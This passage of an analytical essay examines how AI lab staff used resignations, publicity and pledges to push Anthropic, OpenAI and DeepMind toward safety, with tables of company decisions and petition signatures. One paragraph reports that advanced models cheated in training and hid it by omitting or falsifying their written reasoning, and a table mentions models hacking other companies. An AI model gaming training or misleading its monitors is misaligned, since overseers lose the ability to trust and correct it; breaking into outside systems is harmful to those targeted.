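By late November, the worry had spread well beyond the people willing to be named. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Some thought the companies should keep such models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

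The sources' technical complaint was that the models had become better at cheating in training and at hiding it. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced models sometimes left the reasoning out or wrote a misleading version. A researcher who believes this has a reason to object to a model long before anyone proposes to sell it.

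If staff promise to resign when a company releases a model without enough testing, the company can avoid triggering the promise by using the model only internally, for research. Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Staff who agree would need to make their threat depend on training or internal use, which outsiders can't easily observe and which is less likely to anger the public.

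OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Within about a week of the article, Amodei announced the pause in general releases of advanced models. Staff may have influenced that decision, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether they did so through argument, the leak to Axios, or managers' fear of losing them.

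As of early December 2026, no group of lab employees is publicly known to have made a joint threat over safety. Some have discussed pledges and a resignation agreement, and DeepMind's staff have organised a union. A private threat is possible, since DeepMind's founders kept their own threat secret for years. But the employees who spoke to Mills risked their jobs by talking to a reporter, and none is quoted as saying that colleagues planned to leave together.

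### What moved the companies

| What the company did | Labour it had lost over the issue | What outsiders had learned | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI created a safety committee, May 2024 | Both leaders of Superalignment | Leike's account of his team's treatment | Mostly publicity |
| OpenAI tightened its Pentagon agreement, March 2026 | Nobody prominent yet | The terms of the deal, and that staff objected | Publicity, including lost users |
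| OpenAI paused some training, July 2026 | Nobody known | That its models had hacked other companies | The break-in itself |
| Four company heads backed a slower pace, September 2026 | One researcher at Anthropic | That Anthropic's own safety leaders shared his fears | Their own growing worry, hastened by publicity |
| Anthropic paused general releases, November 2026 | Nobody known | That many staff thought the newest models unsafe | Unclear |

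None of these is a clear case of an employer changing a decision because staff quit. That doesn't refute the theory that threats of collective resignation give staff influence, because nobody bargained by threatening to quit.

Publicity worked best where a company could respond with little disruption or already partly agreed. OpenAI could set up a committee without delaying a product, but it did not restore the Superalignment team. The February resignations did not change ChatGPT's advertising or Anthropic's policy. Informing the public also works only if staff know something that other people don't, or are more believable when they say it. A second researcher who resigned with the same warning as Coxon would probably get much less attention.

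### Who is left to object

Departures can weaken the position of the staff who remain if the people who leave are those most willing to join a collective threat. Suppose that at the start of 2024, 20 of OpenAI's 30 long-term safety staff would have signed a pledge to resign together, and that the 14 who left were all among those 20. Only six of the remaining 16 would then have been willing to sign. A pledge that required 15 signatures could have taken effect in January but not by August, even though nobody had changed their mind.

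The real figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's safety staff before and after the departures, and some of the 14 may have left for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's repeated closures of safety teams may also be evidence for it, since a company can close a team more easily when its leaders have left and half its members are looking for other jobs.

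Zvi reproduces a count of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* from the evening of its launch. The count is rough because the number of employees comes from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Employees (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

If OpenAI's staff had signed at Anthropic's rate, about 1,030 of them would have signed instead of 350. One would expect this difference if worried people had been moving from OpenAI to Anthropic for six years. Leike, who made that move, signed as an Anthropic employee. The difference may also have arisen because Anthropic recruits safety-conscious people from elsewhere, and because its staff could see that their chief executive had signed.

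The count also shows that selective attrition has a limit. After years of departures, 350 people at OpenAI, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, were still willing to say publicly that the world might need to slow AI down. By November some colleagues wanted to stop training altogether. Nobody replaced the unhappy customers who left the Nigerian railways, but at an AI lab each more powerful model can turn people who weren't worried before into objectors. The lab may therefore have plenty of objectors but few with the experience, or the trust in one another, to organise.

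Defenders of resignation argue that someone who leaves can warn the people who stay, and Coxon did prompt colleagues to speak. Hubinger gave much the same warning and kept his job, so a public warning doesn't always require a resignation. But at a lab that fires critics or binds them with strict contracts, leaving may be the only way to speak. Losing one objector may then be worth it if several others become willing to object.

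### Where the leavers go

Resignations can also speed up the race between labs, because a researcher who quits one lab often strengthens another. The main example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and run. OpenAI had no such rival in 2020, but by 2026 Anthropic was its most serious competitor, and Coxon described the two companies as racing each other to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Leike joined Anthropic in 2024. Schulman also went there before becoming chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Murati. Sutskever started his own company.

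How much harm this did depends on what would have happened otherwise. Google had more money and computing power than either company, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, so OpenAI would have faced competition anyway. Anthropic also seems to have tried not to start a race, since it had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back until after ChatGPT came out. But that restraint lasted less than a year, and competition would probably have been less intense with one fewer leading lab.

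The founders reply that a new lab can set better standards. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so others copy it. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its policy on when to pause for safety in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. OpenAI promised within hours to copy the embedded evaluators.

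The same mechanism can also lower standards. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Anthropic's reason was competition, some of which its founders had created by leaving OpenAI. A company formed to be more careful than its rivals can raise standards while it is behind or comfortably ahead, but it has a strong incentive to relax them when the race is close.

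Displacement also complicates joint threats. A lab most fears losing researchers to a direct competitor, as OpenAI's board learned when Microsoft offered to hire everyone. Safety staff can therefore frighten their managers by threatening to join a rival, but following through may speed up the race they wanted to slow. If they promise to leave the industry instead, as Kokotajlo did in practice, they avoid helping a competitor, but they give up more money and worry their employer less.
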